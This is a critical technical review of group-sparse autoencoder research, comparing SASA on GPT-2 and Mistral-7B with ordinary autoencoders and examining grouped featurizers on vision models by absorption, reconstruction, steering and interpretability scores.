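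The rule for choosing latents matters here because it excluded any unit that fired on fewer than half of the family's examples. If an ordinary autoencoder had one latent for each month, the twelve together would identify the month perfectly, but none would qualify unless its month made up at least half of the examples.

This rule may have limited the other designs. In smaller dictionaries with an L0 of 30, raising the limit from six latents to 24 did not change the accuracy of TopK, BatchTopK or Matryoshka, presumably because they had no more latents that qualified. So the test shows that units which detect a whole family contain more information about its members in SASA than in the other designs. It doesn't show that ordinary autoencoders lack this information, because they may spread it over narrower latents.

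### Reconstruction and descriptions get worse

On the CE score, which measures how well GPT-2 still predicts text from the reconstructions, SASA reached 98.7 per cent, compared with 99.6 to 99.7 per cent for the others. SASA's reconstructions therefore lost three to four times as much of the model's performance, 1.3 per cent compared with 0.3 to 0.4 per cent.

Some loss is expected at a fixed L0. An ordinary autoencoder can activate any 120 latents, while SASA has to activate them in sets of six, even when a token needs only one direction from a set. By the earlier formula for description length, specifying the active latents takes 179 bits for SASA and 1,089 for the ordinary autoencoder, so SASA has far fewer ways to adapt its code to a token.

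SASA also scored lower on automated interpretability. The judge, a small GPT-4o model, described 1,000 units from each autoencoder and predicted where they would fire. For SASA, each unit was a group, and its activity was measured by the length of its contribution. The judge's accuracy was 83.2 per cent for SASA and 86.3 to 88.4 per cent for the others.

| Design | CE score | First letters, full | First letters, mean | Families, mean | AutoInterp |
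|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.6% | 22.8% | 21.7% | 52.7% | 86.3% |
| BatchTopK | 99.7% | 21.4% | 25.3% | 55.2% | 87.7% |
| Matryoshka | 99.6% | 35.0% | 37.5% | 46.4% | 88.4% |
| SASA | 98.7% | 8.7% | 11.3% | 23.9% | 83.2% |

(The three middle columns give absorption, so lower is better.)

Dalili and Mahdavi suggest that one description may fit a group less well because the group combines several related values. For example, their GPT-2 group covers days, months, years and seasons, but the five passages that activate it most strongly all contain weekday names. A judge who mostly saw such passages might write "days of the week" and then fail to predict that the group also fires on "March" and "1997".

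Another group has the automatic label "titles and awards related to sports and competitions". It responds to the Super Bowl and the Heisman Trophy, but also to the words "football" and "hockey", which form a separate cluster in its subspace.

A low AutoInterp score could mean that the group represents one broad feature that is hard to summarise, or that it contains several features that should be separate. The score doesn't distinguish between these. In either case, a person has to look inside the group to understand it, which takes more work than reading a label.

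### Comparing designs at equal quality

Dalili and Mahdavi repeated the absorption tests in nine settings, combining 12,288, 24,576 or 49,152 directions with an L0 of 60, 120 or 240. SASA had the lowest mean family absorption in all nine, though by only half a point in one. It had the lowest full first-letter absorption in eight settings, but the lowest mean first-letter absorption in only four. With 24,576 directions and an L0 of 60, BatchTopK did slightly better than SASA on both first-letter measures. The large first-letter gains in the main comparison therefore do not appear in every setting.

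All of these comparisons fix L0, and SASA reconstructs worse at the same L0. An ordinary autoencoder could also give up some reconstruction by using fewer latents, and that might reduce its absorption too. The runs with 12,288 directions make it possible to compare designs with similar CE scores instead:

| Design | L0 | CE score | Family absorption | Member prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASA | 120 | 98.5% | 25.5% | 78.2% |
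| Matryoshka | 30 | 98.7% | 26.5% | 52.7% |
| TopK | 30 | 98.7% | 46.8% | 51.6% |
| SASA | 240 | 99.3% | 36.6% | 68.0% |
| TopK | 60 | 99.2% | 43.4% | 66.1% |
| Matryoshka | 60 | 99.2% | 45.9% | 59.9% |

In the upper half of the table, Matryoshka matches SASA on family absorption, although its result is noisy, with a standard deviation of 13 points between seeds. SASA still predicts members much better. In the lower half, SASA's lead over TopK is seven points on absorption, which is within the variation between seeds, and only two points on member prediction. (With a limit of 24 latents, SASA leads by 20 points there, but the rule about firing on half the examples probably held TopK back.)

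These comparisons considerably weaken the case for SASA. Its gains are large at equal L0 but smaller at equal reconstruction quality, where they depend on the design and the sparsity. This fits the width ablation, in which family absorption rose with the number of active groups.

### Mistral-7B

On Mistral-7B, Dalili and Mahdavi compared SASA with the ReLU autoencoder that Engels and colleagues used to find calendar circles. SASA reduced mean first-letter absorption from 66.1 to 25.9 per cent and full absorption from 17.0 to 4.4 per cent. It also reconstructed better, with a CE score of 95.1 per cent against 94.1.

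They did not train these two autoencoders to match:

| | ReLU autoencoder | SASA |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder directions | 65,536 | 32,768 |
| Training tokens | 1 billion | 500 million |
| L0 | 285 | 80 |

The difference in L0 could explain much of the difference in absorption. On GPT-2, BatchTopK's mean first-letter absorption rose from 9.1 to 32.4 per cent when its L0 went from 60 to 240, with no change in design. The baseline also uses the older L1 objective. The Mistral result does show that SASA can be trained on a seven-billion-parameter model and reconstruct its activations reasonably well with half the directions and half the data.

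SASA did not do quite as well in a similar comparison on GPT-2. Its CE score was 97.1 per cent, against 98.0 for a published ReLU autoencoder with the same L0 of 60 but twice as many directions and training tokens.

To compare how the two designs divide the month feature, Dalili and Mahdavi selected units that fired on at least a fifth of the occurrences of some month name but on fewer than 1 per cent of other tokens. This gave 77 latents in the ReLU autoencoder and eight groups in SASA. They then found the unit that contributed most at each point around the ring of months. Twelve different latents held that position in the ReLU autoencoder, and they accounted for 28 per cent of the activity of the selected latents. In SASA only two groups did, and they accounted for 67 per cent of the activity of the selected groups.

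The contrast is smaller if we count directions. For months, SASA's eight groups of width 8 have 64 directions, not many fewer than 77. But SASA sorts them into far fewer units and concentrates the activity in two of those units, which still helps a person who has to inspect the units one at a time.

Splitting by region should leave pairs of groups that overlap heavily. Dalili and Mahdavi measured overlap among the 500 most active groups of a smaller GPT-2 model, using the largest cosine similarity between a direction in one group and a direction in the other. The median across pairs was 0.131, about what randomly placed subspaces of this size would give, and only 0.16 per cent of pairs exceeded 0.5.

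That percentage still amounts to about 200 pairs, which could involve a large share of the 500 groups. The measure also misses cases where two groups capture different axes of the same feature, because those groups are nearly perpendicular. So most pairs of groups represent different things, but many features could still be split in two.

### Steering months and weekdays

The steering experiment tests whether Mistral uses what a group represents. Each prompt is a sentence followed by the same sentence without its last word, as in "The class meets on Monday. The class meets on". Dalili and Mahdavi changed the layer 8 activation at "Monday" and measured the total probability that Mistral gave to weekday names as the next word. They did the same with months.

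To remove a concept, they took the group that best detected its names and deleted the part of the activation that lay in the group's eight-dimensional subspace:

| What they removed | Probability of a month | Probability of a weekday |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.1% | 90.0% |
| The concept's best group | 40.9% | 45.2% |
| Its second-best group | 85.9% | 88.1% |
| The other concept's best group | 84.7% | 88.9% |
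| A random subspace of eight dimensions | 86.1% | 90.0% |
| A random vector of equal length | 86.2% | 89.7% |

The controls show that the effect doesn't come from the size of the change or from removing eight arbitrary dimensions. Removing the weekday group barely affects months, even though both concern the calendar. But Mistral still names a month 40.9 per cent of the time with the best group removed, so the rest of the activation also carries the concept.

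To add a concept, they replaced the month or weekday with an unrelated noun such as "lamp" and added the best group's contribution, averaged over the names of the months or weekdays. Without steering, Mistral gave months a probability of 5.6 per cent. Adding the average contribution once raised this to 34.6 per cent, and doubling it raised this to 78.7 per cent. For weekdays, the figures were 5.0, 52.0 and 80.1 per cent. At double strength, none of the control vectors raised either probability above 12 per cent.

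The vectors also worked in sentences written for a different kind of word. Adding the month vector to weekday prompts, such as "We play tennis on", raised the probability of a month from 0.6 to 56.8 per cent.

These results show that a group can control whether Mistral names a month, but not whether it can control which one, because the measure adds up the probabilities of all twelve months and the added vector is one fixed average. A single latent of an ordinary autoencoder might have the same effect, but Dalili and Mahdavi did not test one. One could test the ring itself by moving the group's code from March to June and checking whether the model's answer changed accordingly.

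*MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) tests more of a subspace by drawing random points from it, blending each one into the activation, and checking whether the model's text mentions the concept. It also checks whether the points together produce many of the concept's members, so a subspace for animals should not yield only mammals. It compares ten methods on six concepts and four language models. The methods include ordinary sparse autoencoders and the mixtures of factor analyzers of Shafran and colleagues, but no group-sparse autoencoder.

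Steering with subspaces offset from the origin was more reliable than steering with single directions or subspaces through the origin. Most of the advantage came from the offset, not the choice of directions. No method consistently did better than prompting.

The vector that Dalili and Mahdavi added is an average, so it acts as an offset, and its success may depend little on the group's other dimensions. A SASA group has no offset of its own, so anyone sampling from its subspace would probably need to estimate one from the group's typical contributions.

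### Replication and larger models

Dalili and Mahdavi report results for one layer each of GPT-2 Small (2019) and Mistral-7B (2023). A limited search of preprints up to October 2026 found no independent replication of SASA and no group-sparse autoencoder trained on a larger language model. Engels and his collaborators also used GPT-2 for their early grouped autoencoders, while Jerpelea and Ananthram tested vision models. Shafran and colleagues trained on Llama-3.1-8B, but their mixtures assign an activation to regions instead of summing contributions from several groups.

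Goodfire, an interpretability company, did much of the work on grouped autoencoders for vision. Its article *Can SAEs capture neural geometry* reports curved features in Llama 3.1 8B, which the company's researchers found by grouping the latents of an ordinary autoencoder after training. They consider this method inefficient and mention that new architectures for finding such features are in development, but do not describe them.

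Compute is probably not the main obstacle to a larger test. On Mistral-7B, Dalili and Mahdavi found that producing the activations for a million tokens took about 25 times as long as training SASA on them, and any autoencoder for that layer needs those activations.

They also argue that groups could need less data. An autoencoder that tiles a feature needs examples for every tile, and the number of tiles can grow exponentially with the feature's dimension. A group only needs enough examples to estimate one subspace, and their bound on that number grows roughly with the square of the dimension.

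For small features, though, Dalili and Mahdavi's bounds do not show that groups need less data. For example, sixteen lines cover a circle in GPT-2's 768-dimensional activations with an allowed error of a tenth of its radius, and about 90 random examples are enough to reach all sixteen with 95 per cent confidence. Their guarantee for estimating the plane requires about 530,000 examples. The guarantee is surely far too cautious, so only an experiment can show whether groups need less data in practice.

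### Does group sparsity suit language?

Fel and colleagues, who built grouped autoencoders for vision models, suspect that group sparsity would fit language and video badly, just as single directions fit curved features badly. They expect that researchers will need a different kind of unit where the structure is temporal, hierarchical, overlapping or compositional.

Text could cause trouble for a grouped autoencoder because the statistical model behind it assumes that features switch on independently. The autoencoder encodes each token separately, but a passage about a trial stays on that subject for hundreds of tokens, so the features of one token help to predict those of the next. Features also depend on each other within a token, since "May" as a month implies the general feature for months. The model also works best when the features' subspaces barely overlap, but two features may share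 a direction.

These objections also apply to ordinary autoencoders, which encode one token at a time and penalize latents individually, which relies on the same assumption of independence. If Fel and colleagues are right, group sparsity may be incomplete for language but no worse than what researchers use now. The objections also don't imply that language models lack curved features, since the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku is one of the clearest examples in any model.

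Dalili and Mahdavi test individual tokens, such as the name of a month, so their results provide no evidence about structure that extends over a passage. The ten families they test also include weekdays, months and colours, for which earlier work had already found shared subspaces. SASA could do well on these families and still be a poor fit for most of what GPT-2 represents. SASA scores lowest on AutoInterp, which samples units from the whole dictionary without choosing a topic in advance.

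The reconstruction results also suggest that groups of six are often wasteful on GPT-2. With 12,288 directions, TopK reaches a slightly higher CE score with 30 active latents than SASA does with 20 active groups, which contain 120 latents. Specifying which groups are active takes about 159 bits, while specifying which TopK latents are active takes about 300. SASA saves about 141 bits here but has to encode 90 more latent values. If each value takes the same number of bits in both codes, SASA's description is shorter only when that number is below about 1.6.

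This calculation is rough because it uses CE scores instead of squared error and ignores the dictionary and the residual. The result also has an explanation that doesn't involve time or hierarchy. Many features of language may have only one or two dimensions, in which case narrower groups would waste less. On the vision model DINOv3, Fel and colleagues found that groups of two to four dimensions gave shorter descriptions than single directions. The same measurement on a language model would test their doubt much better than absorption or steering would, and it would need only the activations and autoencoders with different group widths.

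## Measured gains and costs on vision models

Fel and colleagues tested their featurizers on three vision models. In one of them, the image classifier InceptionV1, researchers already knew of a feature that neurons and ordinary latents split into many pieces.

### One group for every curve orientation

In 2020, Cammarata and colleagues described neurons in InceptionV1's early layers that detect curves. Each neuron responds to a narrow range of orientations, and together they cover most of the full 360 degrees. Gorton later found sparse autoencoder latents that fill most of the gaps, but each latent also covers only its own range.

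Fel and colleagues trained a Grassmannian featurizer with groups of width 16 and ran InceptionV1 on drawings of a curve turned through 360 degrees. One group stayed active at every orientation. Its contribution m(θ) returns to its starting point after a full turn, so a Fourier series can describe it:

$$m(\theta) = \bar{m} + \sum_{\omega \geq 1} \left( a_\omega \cos \omega\theta + b_\omega \sin \omega\theta \right)$$

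For each ω, the vectors a_ω and b_ω span a plane in which the contribution travels around a loop ω times per full turn of the curve. The first mode gives each orientation its own position. The second repeats every 180 degrees, so it has the same value for a curve and the same curve upside down. The third repeats every 120 degrees. The three modes carry 59, 18 and 12 per cent of the variance.

The higher modes make neighbouring orientations easier to tell apart. With the measured mix of modes, the similarity between the contributions for two orientations falls to half when they are about 34 degrees apart, rather than the 60 degrees it would take with the first mode alone. Claude 3.5 Haiku similarly represents the character count in more dimensions than its curve for the count seems to need.

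Each mode takes up a plane, so the first three need six dimensions. A group of width 3, the size Fel and colleagues used for most of their DINOv3 tests, could not hold this feature. But the feature's stable rank would be only about 3.4 if the planes are perpendicular and the first mode is equally strong in both directions.

A Fourier series can fit any closed curve, including a noisy one, so the higher modes might have been an artefact. To check, Fel and colleagues kept the first mode of the group's input, replaced everything else with random noise of equal strength, and passed the result through the same group:

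| Share of variance | ω = 1 | ω = 2 | ω = 3 | ω = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1's own response | 43.6% | 25.9% | 16.8% | 7.4% |
| The group's contribution | 58.9% | 18.3% | 12.0% | 7.2% |
| First mode plus noise | 65.6% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.04% |

This rules out noise, but the test is easy to pass because any response that changes smoothly as the curve turns would put most of its variance into the first few modes. The noise was independent at each of 1,800 orientations, a fifth of a degree apart, so its variance was spread thinly over hundreds of modes. A stricter baseline would use another smooth response, such as an untrained network's response to the same drawings.

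Fel and colleagues also use the second mode to explain why some families of curve neurons repeat every 180 degrees. They infer this from the shared symmetry, without changing the mode to see whether those neurons respond.

The experiment clearly shows that one group can cover a feature that ordinary latents divide among themselves. But Fel and colleagues do not report how many other groups respond to curves, or how much of InceptionV1's curve response this group reconstructs. The percentages describe only the group's own contribution, so they would be about the same if other groups carried part of the feature.

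### Detecting ImageNet classes with one unit

For DINOv3, Fel and colleagues tested whether a single unit could detect a class from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For every class and group, they fitted one direction inside the group's subspace to distinguish patches in images of that class from other patches. They scored each image by the largest projection onto that direction among its 196 patches. They then chose the threshold with the best F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of class images detected, and kept the best group for each class. For the ordinary autoencoder, they used the value of a single latent instead of a projection.

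Groups scored higher than single latents at every number of active units, and the gap grew with group width. A wider group has an advantage even if what it represents is no more coherent, because the researchers can fit a direction within it, which they can't do with a single latent. At the same number of active units, a featurizer of width 4 also has four times as many active coordinates as one with single latents.

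The fitted direction also makes the result harder to interpret, because a heatmap shows the group's length, which may detect the class less well than the best direction inside the group. A fairer comparison would score the length alone, or fit a direction across several ordinary latents that fire together.

Fel and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on all the codes at once. These did better than classifiers trained on DINOv3's raw activations at predicting ImageNet classes, and almost as well at labelling the parts of a scene and estimating depth. So the codes keep most of the information these tasks need, though this doesn't show that any one group is meaningful.

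### What a smooth map shows

The features of a scene often cover connected areas, so a unit that represents one should fire on neighbouring patches. To measure this, Fel and colleagues took the eight strongest units in each image and mapped their activity on the 14-by-14 grid of patches. They used the length of a group's code or the absolute value of a latent, and scaled each map a to unit length. One of their two measures was total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring patches:

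$$\mathrm{TV}(a) = \sum_{p \sim q} |a_p - a_q|$$

With 64 active units, the maps were about five times smoother at width 4 than at width 1. For comparison, a unit that fires equally on a five-by-five square of patches in the middle of the image has a total variation of 4, while one that fires equally on 25 scattered patches, with no two touching, has a total variation of 20, also a fivefold difference.

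A feature with several coordinates can produce such a difference. Suppose a group represents a face, and its code points mostly along one axis at the eyes and another at the nose. The map of each axis is patchy, but the map of the code's length is smoother because the length stays nearly constant across the face. In that case, the smoother map reflects real structure that single latents break up.

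But some of the gain comes from the measure itself, because the length of a vector of several numbers varies less than a single number does. If every coordinate were pure noise on every patch, the total variation would be about 40 per cent lower at width 4, though this is much less than the measured fivefold difference. A group that contains several unrelated features of the same object would also produce a smooth map.

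Smoothness is weak evidence of interpretability. A unit that fires equally on every patch of every image has a total variation of zero, the best possible score, but is useless for describing an image. A unit that detects birds in a distant flock should have a scattered map, and so a worse score. One could test how much grouping itself contributes by combining ordinary latents in fours and measuring the smoothness of their joint length, but Fel and colleagues do not report that comparison.

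### Groups that follow light and shadow

To test the groups under known lighting, Fel and colleagues rendered twelve 3D objects while moving a simulated sun around and above them. They then ranked DINOv3's groups by how closely each group's contribution varied with the lighting across all twelve objects.

The length of one group followed luminance, the amount of sunlight reaching the object, at every height of the sun, and the length of another followed the amount of cast shadow. Both groups were active for all twelve objects, so neither represents a particular shape.

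Fel and colleagues found these groups by searching for the relationship they then displayed. They had thousands of groups to choose from, so the best match would look good even if the relationship were partly accidental. The agreement across very different objects makes a pure accident unlikely, but it would be better to choose the groups using six objects and measure the match on the other six.

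The lighting test also provides little evidence about whether a group was necessary, because luminance is a single number that a single latent could follow. Fel and colleagues expect an ordinary autoencoder to split lighting into many directions, one for each region and intensity, but they do not report running the same search on one. The experiment shows that the groups can reveal a physical property nobody had labelled in the training data, but ordinary latents might do this too.

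### Steering an image generator

The tests on DINOv3 and InceptionV1 involve only observing activations. To see whether a group can control a model's output, Fel and colleagues trained a Grassmannian featurizer with groups of width 16 on Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a model that generates images from text. They found a group that represents pretzels, prompted SDXL to generate a pretzel, and held the group's code at a chosen value for four steps of image generation. Different values produced differently shaped pretzels.

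The chosen values must be ones the model uses. A code of width 16 can be any point in a 16-dimensional space, but the codes that occur in practice lie near a much smaller curved region, so a straight line between two of them may leave it. On the circle of months, for example, the point halfway between January and July is the origin, which represents no month.

For pretzels, Fel and colleagues used codes that had occurred in real activations. To cover a group more systematically, they fitted a Kohonen map and generated one image for each of its points. A Kohonen map is a grid of points that training moves towards the data while keeping neighbours on the grid close together. Fel, Kowal and Byun describe in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* how a hat's brim, crown and orientation change smoothly across the grid, as do the milk pattern, spoon and cup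 in images of coffee. The grid's two axes have no separate meanings.

The evidence is qualitative, because Fel and colleagues show images but don't score how realistic they are or how smoothly they change. They argue that ordinary latents cannot follow a curved region, but they report no comparison with steering by ordinary latents, along straight lines, or with random vectors of equal size. The prompt already asks for a pretzel, so the images don't show that the group makes SDXL draw one.

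Still, Fel and colleagues moved around inside a group and changed which version of the concept appeared, which the steering test on Mistral-7B did not try. In that test, Dalili and Mahdavi added a fixed average and measured whether the model named any month. A quantitative version of the experiments by Fel and colleagues could use a separate vision model to compare images from neighbouring grid points, and repeat the process along a straight path.

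### How much reconstruction error is acceptable

A group that is easier to interpret may reconstruct activations less accurately. The thresholds that Fel and colleagues found by rounding DINOv3's activations can be used to judge this loss: an R² of about 0.8 for classifying images and labelling the parts of a scene, and about 0.9 for estimating depth. At 0.9, depth estimation kept 95 per cent of its accuracy, measured as the share of pixels whose estimated depth was within 25 per cent of the true depth. Fel and colleagues did not retrain the linear classifiers on the rounded activations.

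These thresholds are more informative than R² alone, but they may be too lenient for an autoencoder. Rounding spreads its error over all entries of the activation, but an autoencoder can lose an entire feature while reconstructing everything else well. If that feature is rare, R² will barely change, although a task that depends on the feature may fail. Running the same classifiers on the autoencoders' reconstructions would test this directly.

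At a fixed number of active groups, wider groups improved reconstruction most in small dictionaries, and their advantage shrank as the number of groups grew. Fel and colleagues suggest that a large dictionary can already cover a feature with several small units, which helps reconstruction but splits the feature in the way groups are meant to prevent.

### Guiding groups with labelled objects

Jerpelea and Ananthram found that features can still spread over several groups, so Chang and Krutsylo (2026) add labels to the training in *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*. They keep the vanilla featurizer's architecture and train it on DINOv3 activations for 2,000 photographs from COCO, a dataset in which people have outlined the objects. They use 75 object categories.

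Training has three stages:

1. For each category, collect the patches that its objects cover at least halfway. Find the directions in which these patches have the most energy, and use them as the starting directions of one group. Any remaining groups start at random.
2. Train all groups on reconstruction alone, then choose for each category the groups that will receive guidance.
3. Continue training with two additional losses based on the outlines.

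One of these losses uses the contrast between an object and its surroundings. Let δx be the average activation on the object's patches minus the average on background patches in the same image, and let δr be the same difference in the chosen group's contribution. The loss is

$$\frac{\|\delta x - \delta r\|_2^2}{\|\delta x\|_2^2}$$

One loss is lowest when a single group reproduces the whole contrast, so it directly discourages spreading the object over several groups. The other trains the chosen group's code to be longer on the object's patches than elsewhere. A controller adjusts the weights of the two losses every ten steps. The featurizer needs outlines only during training.

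### Coherence and coverage

Chang and Krutsylo compared four methods, each with 75 groups of twelve directions. The supervised vanilla featurizer uses the same two losses as GGF but starts from random directions and keeps the loss weights fixed. SLiCS, an earlier supervised method, gives each category its own set of directions and allows only nonnegative coefficients.

For every group, three blinded GPT-6.1 Sol reviewers saw three pairs of images with strong responses, with the patches responsible marked. The reviewers judged whether each pair shared a specific meaning, such as an object type, part or material, and whether one theme fitted at least five of the six images.

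| Method | Pairs with a shared meaning | Groups with one theme |
|---|---|---|
| GGF | 93.4% | 99.4% |
| SLiCS | 83.4% | 97.1% |
| Supervised vanilla | 67.9% | 70.7% |
| Vanilla | 59.9% | 66.1% |

A separate review by a Gemini model gave lower scores but also ranked GGF first. All the scores depend on AI reviewers, and strong responses may look more coherent than typical ones.

The small number of groups also puts the vanilla featurizer at a disadvantage, because without supervision it has to combine unrelated things in the same group. Chang and Krutsylo chose 75 groups to give SLiCS one set of directions per category and to make it practical to review every group. In their comparison with SLiCS, GGF activates 32 of the 75 groups on every patch, which is hardly sparse. The vanilla featurizer's score of 59.9 per cent is therefore weak evidence about the dictionaries of thousands of groups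 that Fel and colleagues trained.

The next test measured what share of a category's images a single group could detect. Chang and Krutsylo used 400 images to choose the group and its threshold, aiming for false alarms on about 5 per cent of images without the category, then tested them on another 1,500. One GGF group detected 90.6 per cent of the images in its category, compared with 79.6 per cent for SLiCS.

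Chang and Krutsylo then withheld the labels of about half the categories from training. On those categories, a single group detected 66.1 per cent of images with GGF, 59.2 per cent with the supervised vanilla featurizer and 57.2 per cent with the unsupervised one. Guidance on some objects therefore seems to help modestly with others. Objects from the withheld categories could still appear in the training photographs, and the researchers later used the withheld labels to choose the groups and thresholds.

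### The cost of guidance

Chang and Krutsylo added the parts of the method one at a time, using 4,096 groups. "Capture" here is one minus the contrast loss, pooled over the objects in a category and then averaged over categories. It differs from the capture that Bhalla and colleagues define for a whole curve or surface. The ranking score measures how well the length of a group's code ranks object patches above background patches.

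| Training | Capture | Ranking | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction only | 21.4% | 51.7% | 80.4% |
| With starting directions from outlines | 23.6% | 68.5% | 79.6% |
| With fixed guidance as well | 42.3% | 74.6% | 77.3% |
| With adaptive weights (GGF) | 42.8% | 74.8% | 76.9% |

The starting directions mainly help a group respond in the right place, and the guidance losses produce most of the gain in Capture. The adaptive weights add little. Even with full guidance, the chosen group misses more than half of the contrast. Some of what it misses may not belong in that group, since the background can contain other objects and the contrast includes more than one concept.

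Guidance lowers explained variance by 3.4 points and moves the featurizer from just above the 0.8 threshold to just below it. Chang and Krutsylo had set an error limit 2 per cent above the error of an unguided reference model, and every guided model in this comparison exceeded it. The researchers had already used these 1,500 test images in earlier comparisons, so the result is not an independent confirmation. The comparison with SLiCS is also uneven because GGF has twice as many learned parameters but activates fewer than half as many groups per patch.

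In another experiment, Chang and Krutsylo varied group width while keeping the dictionary at 3,072 directions and allowing at most 48 active latents. Fel and colleagues did not separate group width from the number of active latents on DINOv3. Moving from 16 active groups of width 3 to 3 active groups of width 16 raised Capture from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent, but lowered explained variance from 64.7 to 58.9 per cent and the ranking score from 63.3 to 46.6 per cent. These figures come from a single training run. The drop in explained variance resembles the result on GPT-2, where wider groups also reconstructed less well at a fixed L0.

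### What the labels leave open

Chang and Krutsylo also rebuilt the synthetic test of Fel and colleagues and ran the released featurizers on it. The best-matching group reconstructed 96.8 per cent of a feature's variance with the vanilla design, 93.3 per cent with group lasso and 86.8 per cent with the Grassmannian design. The last figure lies between the high scores of Fel and colleagues and the 0.77 that Jerpelea and Ananthram measured with their own version. Some of the disagreement between those two papers may therefore come from the Grassmannian design, which seems more prone to splitting features than the vanilla one.

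GGF scored 98.2 per cent on the same data. But for this test, Chang and Krutsylo trained it on each feature's true contribution, which nobody knows for a real network. So its small improvement over the vanilla design is little evidence of how well outlines of objects would prevent splitting.

Object categories also don't match a network's features exactly. Training a "bird" group to respond to all birds could merge features that DINOv3 keeps separate, perhaps those for feathers, beaks and wings. The contrast loss uses only averages over an object, so it does not measure whether the group preserves differences within the object, such as the direction a bird faces.

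The need for labels also limits where guidance is useful. Peng, Movva and colleagues argued that the main strength of sparse autoencoders is finding concepts nobody specified beforehand. Guidance can make the groups for known objects easier to read, but it would not have led Fel and colleagues to look for cast shadows.
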